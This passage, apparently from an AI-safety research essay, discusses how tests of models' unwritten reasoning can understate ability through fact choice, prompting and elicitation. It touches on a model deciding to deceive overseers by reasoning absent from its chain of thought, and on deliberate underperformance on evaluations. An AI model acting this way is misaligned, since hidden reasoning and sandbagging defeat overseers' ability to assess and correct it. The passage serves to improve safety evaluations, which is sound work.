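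The choice of facts in a test can also make a model look less capable than it would be in use. N-hop questions are designed to link facts that rarely appear together. A model deciding whether to deceive its overseers might use facts that often appear together in its training text, or that are in its context, such as in a log file or a set of instructions. Models combined such facts more easily in Greenblatt's tests with lookup tables and in Balesni and colleagues' tests with shared training documents.

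A decision reached through such associations is just as absent from the chain of thought as one reached in four silent steps, so it still matters for oversight, even though it arguably shouldn't count as serial reasoning. Evaluators therefore need tests with the relevant facts in the prompt as well as tests of recall. Mathematics problems meet part of this need, since the numbers are in the prompt and the model has to recall only general methods.

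Prompting may understate ability too. Redwood points out that there is no standard way to get a model's best direct answers. A model used to reasoning in writing may do worse than it could when it has to answer at once. Fine-tuning it on similar problems should fix that, but enough fine-tuning can teach the model new skills, and the score would then be too high. Redwood gives this difficulty as one reason to track depth, which doesn't depend on the prompt and is known before training.

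A model could also underperform on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely for most of its evidence on opaque reasoning, because the problems are straightforward and a model would have trouble telling which result served its interests. This argument is reasonable for ordinary mathematics, but it would be weaker for a test with an obvious purpose, such as a request to plan sabotage without writing anything down.

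Elicitation also affects comparisons between models. If Astra uses more of its ability before its first token than Sol does, part of the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes reflects that difference in use. Fine-tuning both models lightly on the same direct-answer problems and measuring them again would show how much of the gap remains. The results from before and after fine-tuning would give a rough range for each model. A developer making a safety case like Schulz's should use the top of that range, because the case fails if the model has a dangerous ability that the prompts didn't bring out.
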